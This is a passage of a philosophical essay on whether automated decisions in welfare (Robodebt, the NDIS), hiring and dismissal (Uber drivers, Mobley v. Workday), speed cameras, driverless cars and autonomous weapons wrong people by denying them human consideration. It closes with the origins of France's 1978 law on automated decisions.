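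Something like her case happened under Robodebt. About 202,000 of the 648,000 people in the class action had debts that were not based on averaging. The government had mostly calculated these debts from payslips and bank statements that people sent in after receiving a Robodebt letter or an earlier, invalid debt. Murphy thought their claims would probably fail in court, and they got no money from the 2021 settlement. When the later settlement also excluded people whose debts had never involved averaging, one objector said it was unacceptable to leave them uncompensated for their "pain and anguish when they have done nothing wrong".

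That objector has a point, but it is hard to say how much it depends on the absence of a human. These people had to search for old records under threat of a debt, while ministers talked about welfare cheats. The same letters written by a human official would have caused much the same anguish. A court's refusal to award money is also weak evidence about whether anyone disrespected them.

A correctly refused claimant may also have no idea why she was turned down. Rubel and colleagues regard this as an informational wrong, separate from any material loss, because people need to understand decisions about them in order to run their lives. In one of their examples, Catherine Taylor of Arkansas applied for federal housing assistance, and an automated check attributed two other women's criminal charges to her. She could dispute the charges only once she knew about them. A correct refusal needs explaining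 too, but a computer can often print the reason, so answering this complaint does not require a human decision. The claimant could still object that no person considered her claim, but that seems a slight grievance where the rule is clear and the refusal correct.

### Judging each case on its merits

However, many rules are not clear. Binns (2022), in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, discusses individual justice, the idea that decision-makers must assess each case on its own merits, without comparing it with earlier cases or generalising from them. Binns argues that only human judgment can meaningfully serve this idea.

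For some benefits there are no merits to assess. Brennan, Sacher and Santow (2026), in *Inquiry into the National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment*, imagine a payment that goes to anyone whose name is on a database of citizens. It would make no difference to the applicant whether a clerk or a computer looked up the name. But deciding whether a woman is too ill to work calls for judgment. She may be able to walk to the shops one day and then spend the next two in bed. A program trained on old claims would predict the outcome of her claim from what officials decided about people like her, and individual justice excludes that kind of comparison.

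Officials generalise as well. A doctor who has examined hundreds of bad backs rightly judges the next one by what she learned from them. Orwat (2024), in *Algorithmic Discrimination From the Perspective of Human Dignity*, considers it ethically troubling to apply group information to individuals, whether a person or an algorithm does it. Individual justice is easier to defend if it means being ready to make exceptions. An official can start from a generalisation and abandon it when she learns something about a claimant that the rule's writers didn't foresee.

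Robodebt could not make exceptions. The Royal Commission called it "extremely rigid", according to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*. But a language model can read a claimant's letter and pick out what is unusual in it, so we can no longer conclude from the rigidity of older systems that only humans can make exceptions. Exceptions also have the same drawback as a judge's discretion, because two claimants with the same illness may get different answers from different officials.

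Australia had this argument again in 2026, over a bill to change the National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which funds support for disabled people. As introduced, the bill allowed computers to make decisions that involve discretion and evaluative judgment. Edward Santow, a former human rights commissioner, and Sarah Sacher objected to this in an article for UTS (2026), though they accepted automating simple, rule-based decisions. They argued that deciding what support somebody needs means considering how a disability affects that person's life. Parliament had passed new laws for the scheme by August, according to NDIS (2026).

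UNSW's *Did we learn nothing from robodebt?* fairly concedes that disabled people are already very familiar with biased human decisions. It replies that removing discretion altogether makes an inaccurate assessment more serious, because nobody can correct the resulting budget. This is a strong practical argument for keeping officials involved, but it concerns errors rather than respect.

### Questions people would rather not answer

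Human attention can itself be humiliating. In "Fairness, Respect, and the Egalitarian Ethos" (1998), the philosopher Jonathan Wolff called one form of this humiliation "shameful revelation". When jobs are plentiful, a man who wants unemployment benefit may have to show that he has failed to find work because he has nothing to offer an employer. Having to persuade an official of this is even worse than believing it about himself. Wolff argued that a welfare system can be scrupulously fair about whom it pays and still damage people's self-respect by what they must disclose.

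A woman claiming disability benefits may have to tell a stranger how she washes and whether she gets to the toilet in time. If software could settle her claim from medical records that the state already holds, nobody would need to ask. Even if she had to type the answers into a form, she might prefer that to watching someone's face as she gave them. An objector who insists that a person consider her case is therefore insisting that someone learn these details, which she may not want.

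The software would not remove all of the shame. Wolff's jobless man still has to make the case that he is unemployable, whether to a person or to a machine. A tactful assessor can also skip questions with obvious answers, which everyone would have to answer on a badly designed form. And if the software refuses the claim, the claimant may have to tell her story to a person anyway to appeal. Even so, Wolff's argument counts heavily against forcing human attention on people. It is compatible with a right to a human decision that claimants can waive, and many might gladly waive it.

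### Why nobody minds an automatic grant

Since 2015 Austria has paid family allowance after most births without waiting for the parents to apply. No official considers whether a particular baby's parents should get the money, and it would be odd for the parents to feel insulted. Yet the system treats them purely as data, just as it would if it refused them.

This counts against the object argument, which says that deciding about people by machine treats them as things. If using a machine were itself wrong, an automatic grant would wrong the parents too, and the money would only make up for it. The simple version of the Kantian objection avoids this result because it requires human attention only before a grave harm. That seems right, but it implies that being processed by a machine is degrading only when the machine does something to people that they could reasonably object to.

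It then matters whether a refusal harms anyone. Stopping a payment that someone lives on, or taking back money she has already spent, clearly harms her. Turning down a new claim from someone who is not entitled to the benefit takes nothing that was hers, though it may leave her in desperate need. The recommendations of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) fit this distinction. It recommended a clear route to review, plain explanations and published rules for automated decisions in general, and also that staff consider each person's circumstances before they start recovering a debt.

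Brennan and colleagues distinguish more directly between granting and refusing. They would generally forbid computers to exercise discretion, except for the "clear and unambiguous benefit" of the person affected. A welfare office could follow this rule by letting software approve the easy claims and sending the rest to officials. The danger is that officials would come to regard every claim they receive as suspect because the software hadn't approved it, as Dutch officials did with cases given high risk scores.

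Many decisions are also both grants and refusals. Brennan and colleagues cite an audit of the system that calculates Australian pensions, which estimated that it underpaid pensioners by A$1.33 billion and overpaid them by A$3.67 billion between July 2021 and June 2024. Officially, the underpaid pensioners had still been granted a pension. Similarly, a man who needs thirty hours of care a week but is granted twenty under a disability plan has been refused ten, and he may not have been told so in writing.

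## Is it wrong to let an algorithm reject job applicants or dismiss workers?

A benefit office has to pay everyone who qualifies, but a company with one vacancy has to turn down almost every applicant, including people who could do the job well. Nobody has a right to a particular job. Kant thought a contract needs the agreement of both sides, so an applicant cannot acquire a claim to a post just by offering to fill it. Employers also hire for their own purposes, and the people they reject can usually apply somewhere else.

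Human recruiters don't set a high standard for software to meet, either. A 2018 eye-tracking study by the jobs site Ladders found that recruiters' first look at a CV lasted 7.4 seconds on average. At that speed, a recruiter can get through 300 applications in 37 minutes. Giving each one five minutes would take 25 hours.

### What employers owe applicants

The company owes the applicant fair criteria, but not the job itself, or it would owe the job to the other 299 applicants as well. An employer who will not consider women treats them as having lower standing than men, which clearly breaches the formula of humanity. But this duty does not require a human to decide, because a program can apply fair criteria too, and using a recruiter does not guarantee them.

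Kant's example of the lying promise suggests that the company owes her honesty too. Suppose its advertisement asks for a letter addressed to the hiring manager, and she spends an evening writing one. The company knows that software will reject most of the applicants and that nobody will read their letters. She gives up her evening because of a false belief the company encouraged, and she cannot agree to an arrangement she does not know about. This is a small version of what the borrower does to the lender. A company that advertises a post it has already promised to the director's nephew deceives applicants in the same way, without any software. Either company could correct this by telling applicants the truth, without having a person read the letters.

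It is harder to say whether the company owes her consideration by a human. If a seven-second glance is enough, the duty is so easy to meet that it protects hardly anything. If it is not enough, most employers were wronging most applicants long before they had software, which some objectors might accept. More plausibly, the duty grows with what the employer has asked of the applicant. A stranger who sent the same CV to forty companies has little claim on anyone's attention. Someone who has come to two interviews and done a day's unpaid trial work has a much stronger claim, and it would be shabby to let a program turn her down on her scores. But then her claim comes from what she has done at the company's request, and not just from her dignity, since the stranger has equal dignity.

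### Dismissal

A worker has committed more to a job than any applicant has. She may have turned down other jobs or moved house for it, and she pays her rent out of her wages. Her employer also uses her, in the ordinary sense that a passenger uses a taxi driver, whereas a company that rejects a stranger makes no use of him. So the part of Kant's formula about using people merely as means fits employment well, though it fits soldiers and applicants badly. An employer may use her labour on terms she could agree to. Few people would happily agree to let a program end their job overnight without anyone hearing their side. Many American workers do accept jobs they can lose without being given a reason, though often because they have no better offer.

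Whether it is wrong to let an algorithm dismiss a worker depends largely on the reason for the dismissal. If a factory closes a production line and lays off its twenty most recent hires, it is following a rule that a spreadsheet could apply, and it isn't blaming any of them. A company that dismisses a worker for fraud is accusing her of something, and she may have an answer, so her case is closer to the burglar's.

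Some drivers for the ride-hailing company Uber were in this position. On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal decided three linked cases under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which restricts decisions based solely on automated processing, with exceptions for consent and contracts. One case was about the dismissal of four Uber drivers, three in Britain and one in Portugal, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. In the other two, drivers wanted data from Uber and its rival Ola.

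Uber had closed the four drivers' accounts for fraud and told them that the decision was final. According to *Uber judgment*, an account of the case by the law firm BDK Advokati, Uber argued that its software used dozens of rules to look for signs of fraud, but that two members of its risk team made the final decision and had to examine other facts besides the software's output. The court did not accept this defence for three of the drivers. Uber had not explained how its staff had influenced the decision, and the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted these drivers or let them give their side. According to Turner (2023), a barrister, the court found that the human checks were hardly more than "a purely symbolic act", though the lower court had accepted them.

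Uber had interviewed the remaining driver before closing the account, so the court found it plausible that a human had really been involved in that decision. This driver lost the account like the others, but the interview affected the ruling. The court therefore distinguished between the four cases much as a Kantian would, although it was applying a regulation and not a moral theory. It was also sensible to look for an interview. Someone who reads a fraud warning and clicks "confirm" has taken part in the decision, but the driver has had no chance to explain to her, for example, that he had lent his phone to his brother.

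In the data cases, drivers asked how the companies' algorithms matched them with passengers, set fares and estimated how likely a driver was to be committing fraud. The court granted most of what the drivers wanted. Metikoš (2023), in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, explains that the companies had to disclose which factors the algorithms used and roughly how much weight each carried, so that drivers could understand the reasons for a decision. The companies could not withhold everything by calling it a trade secret. Uber did not comply with the dismissal ruling, and that October a court ordered it to pay €584,000, according to Eurofound (2023), an EU agency.

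### How people feel about it

Drivers who take a company to court already mind how it treated them, so their cases don't show how common such feelings are. *When Eliminating Bias Isn't Fair* (Newman, Fast and Harmon, 2020) compared reactions to personnel decisions by algorithms and by humans, using four laboratory experiments with 798 people in total and a randomised experiment with 1,654 people in an organisation. People thought a decision less fair when an algorithm made it than when a human made the same decision, because they felt that the algorithm reduced them to numbers and ignored qualities that are hard to measure.

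This complaint was largely about information, though it sounds like the object argument. Participants assumed that the algorithm had less information about the person than a human would, and so a less accurate basis for its decision. Suppose an applicant is upset because she thinks the software didn't factor in the six years she spent running a youth club. If she learned that it had counted them in her favor, she might stop minding, but a Kantian would still object.

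Another paper, by Binns and colleagues (2018), takes its title from a participant's remark that an automated decision was "reducing a human being to a percentage". In three studies, they asked people to judge imaginary decisions and varied how the decisions were explained. The style of explanation affected how just people thought a decision was, but only when they could compare several styles. Some participants objected that the decisions were undignified. Others complained that they were arbitrary or generalised from other people, and neither of these complaints depends on Kant's ethics.

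Actual job seekers seem to have been more relaxed. Jabarian and Henkel (*Voice AI in Firms*, 2025) ran an experiment with a firm recruiting customer service staff in the Philippines. Between March and June 2025, the firm randomly assigned 67,056 applications to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. The AI followed the same interview guide as the recruiters. It began each call by saying that it was an AI and that a human would review the interview and decide whether to offer the job.

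| | Human interviewer | AI interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Applications assigned | 13,557 | 40,103 |
| Received a job offer | 8.70% | 9.73% |
| Willingness to recommend the firm to a friend, out of 10 | 8.84 | 8.97 |
| Reported gender discrimination by the interviewer | 5.98% | 3.30% |

The last two rows come from a survey that only 14 per cent of those invited completed, and the difference in willingness to recommend the firm could be due to chance. Applicants found the AI less natural to talk to, but they rated the two kinds of interview about equally fair and felt about equally that the interviewer valued their time.

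When applicants could choose, 78 per cent chose the AI (82 per cent of those who applied remotely and 69 per cent of those who came to a recruitment centre). This may have been mostly for convenience, because they could talk to the AI straight away but had to wait for a recruiter. Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* adds that applicants may have expected the AI to be more objective. But 5 per cent of applicants ended their interview because they did not want to speak to an AI.

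The 78 per cent figure is weaker evidence about automated rejection than it appears, because human recruiters made every hiring decision, whoever had conducted the interview. They had the recording, a transcript and the results of a written test. Applicants who chose the AI were therefore choosing only their interviewer, and they knew that a person would judge their answers. An earlier stage came closer to automated rejection. Software scored remote applications by how much detail they contained, and the firm screened out those that scored too low. But the experiment began after this stage, so it cannot show how the applicants who were screened out felt about it.

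*From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of recruitment systems, also notes that the experiment covered only one provider, one labour market and one type of job. Applicants elsewhere may be less patient. In *Better Together* (2025), another hiring experiment, researchers invited 4,323 applicants to an AI interview and 1,108 completed it. But the interviews took 30 to 40 minutes, and many applicants might also have skipped a human interview of that length.

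### Feeling disrespected and being disrespected

People can feel insulted by a decision that treated them well. A candidate may resent being interviewed by someone younger, though the interviewer has done nothing wrong. People can also be content with treatment that wrongs them. In "Servility and Self-Respect" (1973), the Kantian philosopher Thomas Hill described a wife who gladly defers to her husband in everything because she believes her wishes count for less than his. Her happiness does not show that the arrangement respects her, and Hill thought her attitude was part of what was wrong with it.

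So the resentment that Newman and his co-authors found does not show that algorithms disrespect employees, nor do the good ratings in the Philippines show that the AI respected applicants. Feelings are direct evidence only for the message argument, which depends on what people take an act to mean. They are at most a clue for the other versions of the objection. Asking what would make the feeling go away helps identify its cause. If better data would, the person was worried about accuracy. If an apology from the manager would but better data would not, respect is a more likely explanation.

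An applicant's choice of interviewer can show more than her feelings about it, because if she knowingly picks the AI, she has given up any claim she had to a human interviewer. Someone who badly needs a job may not feel free to refuse what an employer suggests, but Jabarian and Henkel's applicants were still considered for the job whichever interviewer they chose. If employers do owe applicants a human interviewer, most of these applicants seem to have been willing to do without one.

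### One system, many employers

When people say that a rejected applicant can go elsewhere, they assume that the next employer will judge her afresh. Suppose ten employers each turn down half of their applicants at the first stage. If their judgments are independent, the chance that all ten will reject an average applicant is 1 in 1,024. If all ten use the same program with the same settings, the chance is 1 in 2. Human recruiters share many prejudices, so their judgments are never fully independent, but no single recruiter can shut an applicant out of all ten companies as a shared program can.

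Shared data can have the same effect as a shared program. Catherine Taylor, the Arkansas woman whose housing application went wrong because of other women's criminal charges, also lost a job at the Red Cross because a background-check company confused her with somebody of the same name. Rubel and colleagues report that she found at least ten more companies with false reports about her. One of them had a policy of never correcting its records. Orwat warns that even a system with a low error rate can do widespread harm if many companies rely on it.

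Rejecting applicants by algorithm can be a problem even when the algorithm makes no errors. For most jobs there isn't one correct ranking of the applicants. Some managers like people who have changed careers and others distrust them, so a man who has changed careers eventually finds work. If every company uses the same program and it marks down career changers, he may never work in his field, even though each company could defend its own decision. Someone with no medical training can't get work as a surgeon anywhere either, but nobody has wronged him, because he can't do the job.

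The philosophers Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman made a similar argument in *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022). They thought that a single company does not necessarily wrong applicants by using an arbitrary criterion, but that when many companies use the same one, it can shut people out of a wide range of opportunities. One remedy they discussed is adding some randomness to the programs, which would give the man with the odd CV a chance of an interview without anybody having to think about him. So exclusion is a serious objection to automated hiring, perhaps the most serious, but it is not mainly an objection to the absence of a human.

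Kantians have their own reason to worry about exclusion, because someone no employer will hire may have to depend on other people's charity. Exclusion also weakens the distinction between companies and the state, on which Asaro's principle about human officials relies. Orwat cites a 2019 decision in which Germany's Federal Constitutional Court said that a private company may become so dominant that basic rights bind it almost as strictly as they bind the state. That case was about control over personal information, but if a few software suppliers decided who could work in an industry, applicants would depend on them much as claimants depend on a benefit office.

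### *Mobley v. Workday*

An American lawsuit is testing whether a software supplier can be legally responsible for its customers' decisions to reject job applicants. Workday sells recruitment software to more than 11,500 organisations. Derek Mobley, a black man over 40 with a disability, sued it in federal court in California in February 2023. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies using its tools and was rejected every time. Some rejections came within hours, according to Dayton's BIN 1340's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026). The plaintiffs cite testimony from a Workday witness that the company's system handled more than 356 million applications and more than 27 million job offers in 2024, or about thirteen applications for each offer.

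The judge, Rita Lin, rejected the claim that Workday meant to discriminate, but let the plaintiffs argue that its tools disadvantaged some groups. She also let them argue that Workday acts as the employers' agent. Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) explains that she did so partly to avoid a loophole that would leave nobody liable. In May 2025 she gave preliminary approval for applicants over 40 to join a collective claim. Akin's *District Court Grants Preliminary Certification of Collective Action for Discrimination Claim* says she relied on the allegation that Workday applied one recommendation system to all of them.

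Most of the rulings in 2026 have gone against Workday. In June, Lin allowed claims under California law and a claim that the software screens out disabled people through signs such as gaps in their employment history, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). In July, she refused to let Workday immediately appeal a ruling on the age claims, as Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reports. In September, the plaintiffs asked for permission to sue on behalf of much larger groups of applicants. Workday opposed this on 10 November and asked Lin to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people have joined. She will hear both requests on 9 March 2027. No court has yet decided whether the software discriminated against anyone.

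Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that Workday describes itself as "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". Workday argues that each customer decides which features to switch on and how to configure them, and that there is no evidence its AI ever scored most of the 15,000. If that is true, the calculation about ten employers using one program with the same settings exaggerates how similar employers' decisions are.

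Workday also says that applicants described the same treatment, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. Workday has an obvious interest in saying this, but applicants probably cannot tell whether a program or a busy recruiter ignored them, which is another reason not to rely on how rejection feels.

Mobley's case is about discrimination, so he could win without the court deciding that a person should have read his applications. His victory would not help a healthy, white thirty-year-old man whom the same software had rejected a hundred times, even if no human had ever looked at that man's CV.

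## Does the objection condemn too much?

Machines already make many decisions about people without anyone considering the individual case. A roadside camera photographs a speeding car, and the owner gets a fine. A bank's software blocks a card after someone uses it to buy three phones. A scanner marks a multiple-choice exam. A driverless car may have to swerve towards one pedestrian to miss another. Few people think these decisions insult anyone's humanity, so a critic can argue that the Kantian objection condemns too much.

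1. If the Kantian objection is sound, it is wrong to use speed cameras, card-fraud blocks, machine-marked exams and driverless cars.
2. It is not wrong to use them.
3. Therefore the Kantian objection is not sound.

Anyone who is sure of the objection can reverse this argument from absurd consequences by keeping the first premise, adding that the objection is sound, and concluding that speed cameras are wrong. People have come to accept consequences that once seemed ridiculous. In 1792 the English philosopher Thomas Taylor mocked Mary Wollstonecraft's case for the rights of women by arguing that similar reasoning would give rights to animals, but many readers today would accept that both have rights.

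If the objection implies that speed cameras are wrong, logic does not settle whether to reject the objection or condemn the cameras, but the objection cannot be more likely to be true than the claim that the cameras are wrong. A reader who is 95 per cent sure that speed cameras are fine can therefore be at most 5 per cent confident in the objection. If she is only 90 per cent sure that the objection has this implication, the maximum rises to 15 per cent, and if she is 50 per cent sure, it rises to 55 per cent. An objector therefore does better to show that the objection does not apply to speed cameras than to argue against them.

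The reader's confidence in speed cameras seems to rest on more than habit, because a police officer could add almost nothing to a reading of 47 miles an hour in a 30 zone. *Burden of Proof in the Autonomous Weapons Debate* argues that the burden of proof falls on different sides for different classes of argument. Here it probably falls on the objector, since the premise that a human must weigh each case is much less secure than the judgment that a speeding fine is harmless.

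The simple version of the objection covers only grave harm, so it does not apply to the fine, the blocked card or most exams. Driverless cars are harder to exclude, since they sometimes kill people. The interpersonal argument is not limited to grave harm. The Strategy Bridge's *Respect for Persons and the Ethics of Autonomous Weapons* calls this a problem, because every use of an autonomous system breaks the relationship that the argument requires, and adds that Sparrow recognises the problem.

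### Driverless cars

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser wanted the right-reasons argument not to apply to driverless cars. In a passage that Dombrovszki quotes, they warned that any account of whether autonomous weapons are permissible risks ruling out machines that most people regard as harmless or good. They defended the exemption for cars with two reasons taken together. Engineers build cars to make traffic safer, so making lethal choices is not part of a car's ordinary function. A car would also rarely face such a choice, whereas a weapon would face one all the time.

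But they did not insist on the exemption. They wrote that any machine making decisions about life and death ought to meet "a high bar", and thought it plausible that no autonomous system could. They also allowed that any legitimate objection to the weapons might count against peaceful machines too.

Dombrovszki thinks that the exemption fails and that philosophers hold weapons to a stricter standard than cars. In reply to the point about frequency, he argues that enemy soldiers are legitimate targets, so only accidental killings of civilians should count, and cars and weapons differ much less in how often they cause those. Also, nobody has said how many lethal decisions are too many. Weapons can have a good purpose too, since a state fighting a just war uses them to protect innocent people and to reach peace sooner.

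His first reply relies on an assumption that Purves and his co-authors reject, since they think that even someone who kills a legitimate target must do it for the right reasons. But he is right to ask for a number. If a hospital let a program choose which patient should die, doing so only once a year would not excuse it. The point about frequency looks like an addition meant to exempt cars from the objection.

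The point about purpose is stronger, because even in a just war an autonomous weapon serves its purpose by killing. But it rests on Heyns's distinction between harm by design and harm by accident, which is not part of the right-reasons argument. If Purves and his co-authors narrowed their argument to deliberate killing, it would no longer apply to driverless cars, but it would also no longer apply to a program that refuses patients a life-saving drug.

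Cars are a poor counterexample for a simpler reason. A driver who is about to hit somebody has perhaps a second to react, and does so by reflex, so the pedestrian loses no consideration when software takes over. He may even gain some, because engineers can spend months on how a car should treat people in the road. According to Dombrovszki, human error causes over 90 per cent of traffic accidents, so banning driverless cars could also lead to many deaths.

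An objector who accepts self-driving cars because a driver in an emergency barely has time to think also has to accept some autonomous weapons. A soldier surprised at close range thinks no longer than the driver does, so a machine that returned fire in his place would deprive the enemy of very little human deliberation.

Dombrovszki concludes that people should either welcome both autonomous weapons and other potentially lethal AI or rule out both, and he says he is not arguing for the weapons. So even if he has found a double standard, that does not show which standard to give up.

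### Soldiers, missiles and mines

The objection may also condemn things that armies have done for generations. Soldiers kill out of fear, hatred or loyalty to their friends, and some think only of the order. If everyone who kills must act for the right reasons, many of them do wrong even when their cause is just. *Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill* concludes that soldiers' reasons favour human troops over machines only if the troops are ideal, and that even then the lives autonomous weapons could save might matter more. *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons* also rejects the argument as unsound.

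Purves and his co-authors anticipated part of this. They pointed out that an army may know that a few sociopaths will slip through recruitment, but that this is different from sending sociopaths to the front as a policy, and that using autonomous weapons would be a policy. This is a good answer about sociopaths but a weaker one about ordinary soldiers, because armies also have a policy of training recruits to shoot without stopping to reflect.

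Jenkins and Purves (2016), two of the same philosophers, make this kind of criticism of Sparrow. In their reply, which has the same title as his article, *Robots and Respect*, they call his distinction between autonomous weapons and accepted ones "illusory". The comparison with cruise missiles supports them, since a missile crew may know which building it is aiming at but not who is inside. Jenkins and Purves add that if an army could permissibly send soldiers but expects autonomous weapons to kill fewer civilians, using the weapons is consistent with an ordinary understanding of respect.

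Someone could also keep the objection and conclude that long-range missiles and artillery are wrong. Banning those is a much larger demand than banning weapons hardly anyone has used. But the conclusion is not absurd, as condemning speed cameras would be, because many people already feel uneasy about killing from a great distance.

Sparrow's rejoinder, *Robots as “Evil Means”?* (2016), defends the idea that some weapons are evil in themselves. He grants that only the most hardline moralist would refuse to use one no matter how many lives were at stake. But he writes that if a weapon is evil in itself, using it is "a moral tragedy" even when it saves lives. This deals with the point about civilians, because saving them could justify an attack without making it respectful to the soldiers it kills.

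The comparison with missiles needs a different answer. Sparrow's interview with *Ethics & International Affairs* suggests one: the autonomous weapon itself determines, in some sense, who should live or die, whereas a missile crew has at least chosen the building. According to its subtitle, Sparrow's *Robots and Respect Revisited* moves from autonomous weapon systems to autonomous military operations. The comparison is much weaker there, because if machines planned a whole operation, nobody would have chosen even the building.

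The objection has a stranger consequence for landmines. An ordinary mine kills whoever steps on it, without making any decision. Suppose engineers invent a mine that can recognise civilians and let them pass. Purves and his co-authors accept that their argument counts against the new mine and not the old one, because only the new one chooses whom to kill. They avoid the absurd conclusion that we should prefer the old mine by treating their objection as a serious reason that other reasons can outweigh, and sparing children is an excellent reason to use the new one. Someone who thinks that nothing can outweigh dignity cannot give this answer.

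How much harm, then, should an objector accept for the sake of the principle? In a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, one supporter of a total ban on autonomous weapons admits that if they cut casualties by even 10 per cent, it would be difficult to choose philosophical principle over the lives saved. He replies that military strategy, not rogue soldiers, causes most unlawful deaths, so armies could save those lives by changing their strategy. If he is right, a ban would lead to fewer avoidable deaths than it seems to, provided armies actually made that change.

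Madock (2024), in *Robot warfare*, takes the argument from absurd consequences furthest. He imagines wars in which nobody dies, because states have agreed to fight only with robots, in a zone with no civilians, and to accept the result as duellists would. Madock argues that the objections based on respect, reasons and responsibility would still condemn such wars, because the robots lack all three, and that the objections must therefore be mistaken.

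This seems to misread at least the first two. They concern what happens to a person when a machine decides to kill him, and in Madock's war there is no such person. A machine's inability to respect people is not a fault when there is nobody for it to respect. Madock says he wants to push philosophers to look harder for what makes autonomous weapons wrong, and his example helps, since it suggests that the wrong depends on there being a victim.

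### The case for automating both

Linking weapons to courts can also lead to the conclusion that both should be automated, which neither side in this dispute wants. MacIntosh (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and the Nature of Law and Morality*, treats the two alike and argues that the values of the rule of law favour automation.

1. The rule of law requires officials to apply general principles impartially.
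2. Human officials are biased, weak-willed and easily exhausted.
3. People can build machines without these failings, because they can design them at leisure and check one another's work.
4. Therefore the rule of law requires people to automate the making, applying and enforcing of law as far as they can.

His military example is a civil war in which a foreign government wants one side to win but fears that side would use any weapons it received to take revenge. The government could instead send autonomous weapons programmed to win the war without taking revenge.

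MacIntosh expects the reply that law consists largely of argument about ambiguous rules. He imagines a machine judge that picks at random among the readings the two parties propose, then searches past cases for an argument to support its choice. If it finds none, it tries another reading. He thinks people who did not know about the random choice might find its rulings plausible. He also thinks that "good enough is all that law ever is", and that machines can therefore produce good enough law.

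The example weakens his argument. If two readings of the law are equally defensible and one means four more years in prison, this machine could give different sentences to burglars whose cases are identical, which is one of the human faults automation was supposed to prevent. The reasons it gave each burglar would also have played no part in choosing his sentence.

MacIntosh concedes in a footnote that a judge may be obliged to have certain feelings when passing sentence, as part of expressing the community's disapproval, whereas a necessary killing might be better done coldly. This concession fits the argument from blame. If it is right, the case for having a human decide is stronger in the courtroom than on the battlefield.

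### Where could the objection stop?

An objector who wants to condemn automated weapons but not speed cameras must limit the objection. It could require a human to decide only when the stakes are high, only when the decision judges the person, only when the rules leave discretion, or only when the two sides already have a relationship. The table shows how each limit applies to the examples above and to the burglar, the claimant and the applicant.

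| Case | Are the stakes high? | Does it judge the person? | Do the rules leave discretion? | Is there a prior relationship? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapon | Yes | Hardly | Yes | Only if combatants have an agreement |
| Driverless car | Yes, in a crash | No | Yes | No |
| Speed camera | No | Slightly | Very little | Yes, between citizen and state |
| Card-fraud block | Rarely | No | Yes | Yes, between customer and bank |
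| Machine-marked exam | Sometimes | Only the answers | Not if it is multiple choice | Usually |
| Prison sentence | Yes | Yes | Usually | Yes, between citizen and state |
| Refusal of a benefit | Often | Only if the office alleges fraud | Sometimes | Yes, between citizen and state |
| Rejection of a job application | Rarely | In part | Yes | Rarely |

A limit on the objection is principled if it follows from the reasons for wanting a human to decide, and if the objector accepts its results even when she dislikes them. If she chose the limit because it fits the conclusions she already held, it adds no support to her case.

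Limiting the objection to cases where the people involved have a prior relationship works badly. A bank clerk would have to consider each blocked card, but an enemy soldier would have no claim to consideration, because he is a stranger to the people who kill him. Counting an imaginary agreement between armies as a relationship would include him, but that looks like choosing the limit to fit the answer. Relationships do create duties, as Susienka argues about judges, so they can strengthen a claim, but they cannot determine where such claims begin.

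The argument from blame supports limiting the objection to decisions that judge a person, but the objection would then barely apply to lawful killing in war. An objector who accepted this limit could still argue against sentencing software, but she would lose most of her argument against autonomous weapons.

The mercy argument suggests discretion as the test, but on its own that test covers too many decisions, including every shortlist a recruiter draws up. Under this test, a legislature could also cancel the burglar's claim to a human decision by fixing his sentence in advance, and it seems doubtful that a wrong to him could be avoided so easily.

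Limiting the objection to high-stakes decisions can be defended, although it may look like a way to avoid awkward cases, since Kant's formula applies to small loans as well as large ones. Attention is scarce, and how much of it people can reasonably demand depends on what it would do for them. If a country issues a million camera fines a year, spending five minutes of an officer's time on each would occupy about 50 officers and change hardly any of the fines. Spending an hour of a judge's time on each of 10,000 burglars would occupy about six judges and could change years of a man's life. The limit is imprecise, but it does not remove every case that is awkward for the objector, because the objection still covers driverless cars.

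Stakes and discretion work better as a combined test, which gives a person a claim to a human decision when a lot depends on it and something about them could properly change the result. This excludes speeding fines, because too little is at stake, and multiple-choice exams, because they leave no room for discretion. Driverless cars meet both conditions, but they are exempt because nobody can weigh a pedestrian's case in half a second, and Kantians generally accept that nobody has a duty to do the impossible. The exemption is principled, since it also applies to a machine that most objectors would rather ban, one that returns fire at close range.

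The combined limit has other unwelcome results. MacIntosh mentions the checklists that some countries use to decide whether to admit refugees, and calls the officials who fill them in "very slow cogs" in a machine. A refugee's life may depend on the score, and her story may contain something that the checklist's designers never thought of. If the official may only add up the answers, the refugee has as much to complain about as if a computer had added them up.

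## Does the legal right to a human decision rest on human dignity?

European law has protected people from some automated decisions since 1978, decades before anyone campaigned against autonomous weapons. If lawmakers did this because they thought such decisions violate human dignity, they accepted something like the Kantian objection for everyday decisions before critics applied it to war. The law gives the objection little support if they had other reasons, such as fear of mistakes.

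### The French law of 1978

In November 1974 the French president gave a commission six months to propose ways to ensure that computing would respect private life and liberties, according to its report, the *Rapport Tricot* (1975). The government presented a bill in 1976, whose history Celeste and De Gregorio trace in *Digital Humanism*. The bill would have forbidden courts and officials to assess someone's behaviour solely by automated data processing. It also gave people a right to know and contest the data and the logic that a computer had used against them.

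The law parliament passed in 1978 was stricter on courts than on anyone else. A court could not base a judgment of someone's behaviour even partly on an automated profile of his personality. Government offices and private companies could use such a profile as long as they did not base the decision on it alone. No other country in Europe had a rule like this.

A French parliamentary committee explained the stricter rule in 1977. It wanted to preserve the character of court decisions, which it called "certainly fallible, but essentially human", and it thought that people should not escape their responsibilities, above all that of judging one another. Asaro and Heyns said much the same about courts decades later. The committee admitted that judges make mistakes, so it did not have the naive faith in human decision-makers that a Verfassungsblog post (2025) criticises in EU technology law.

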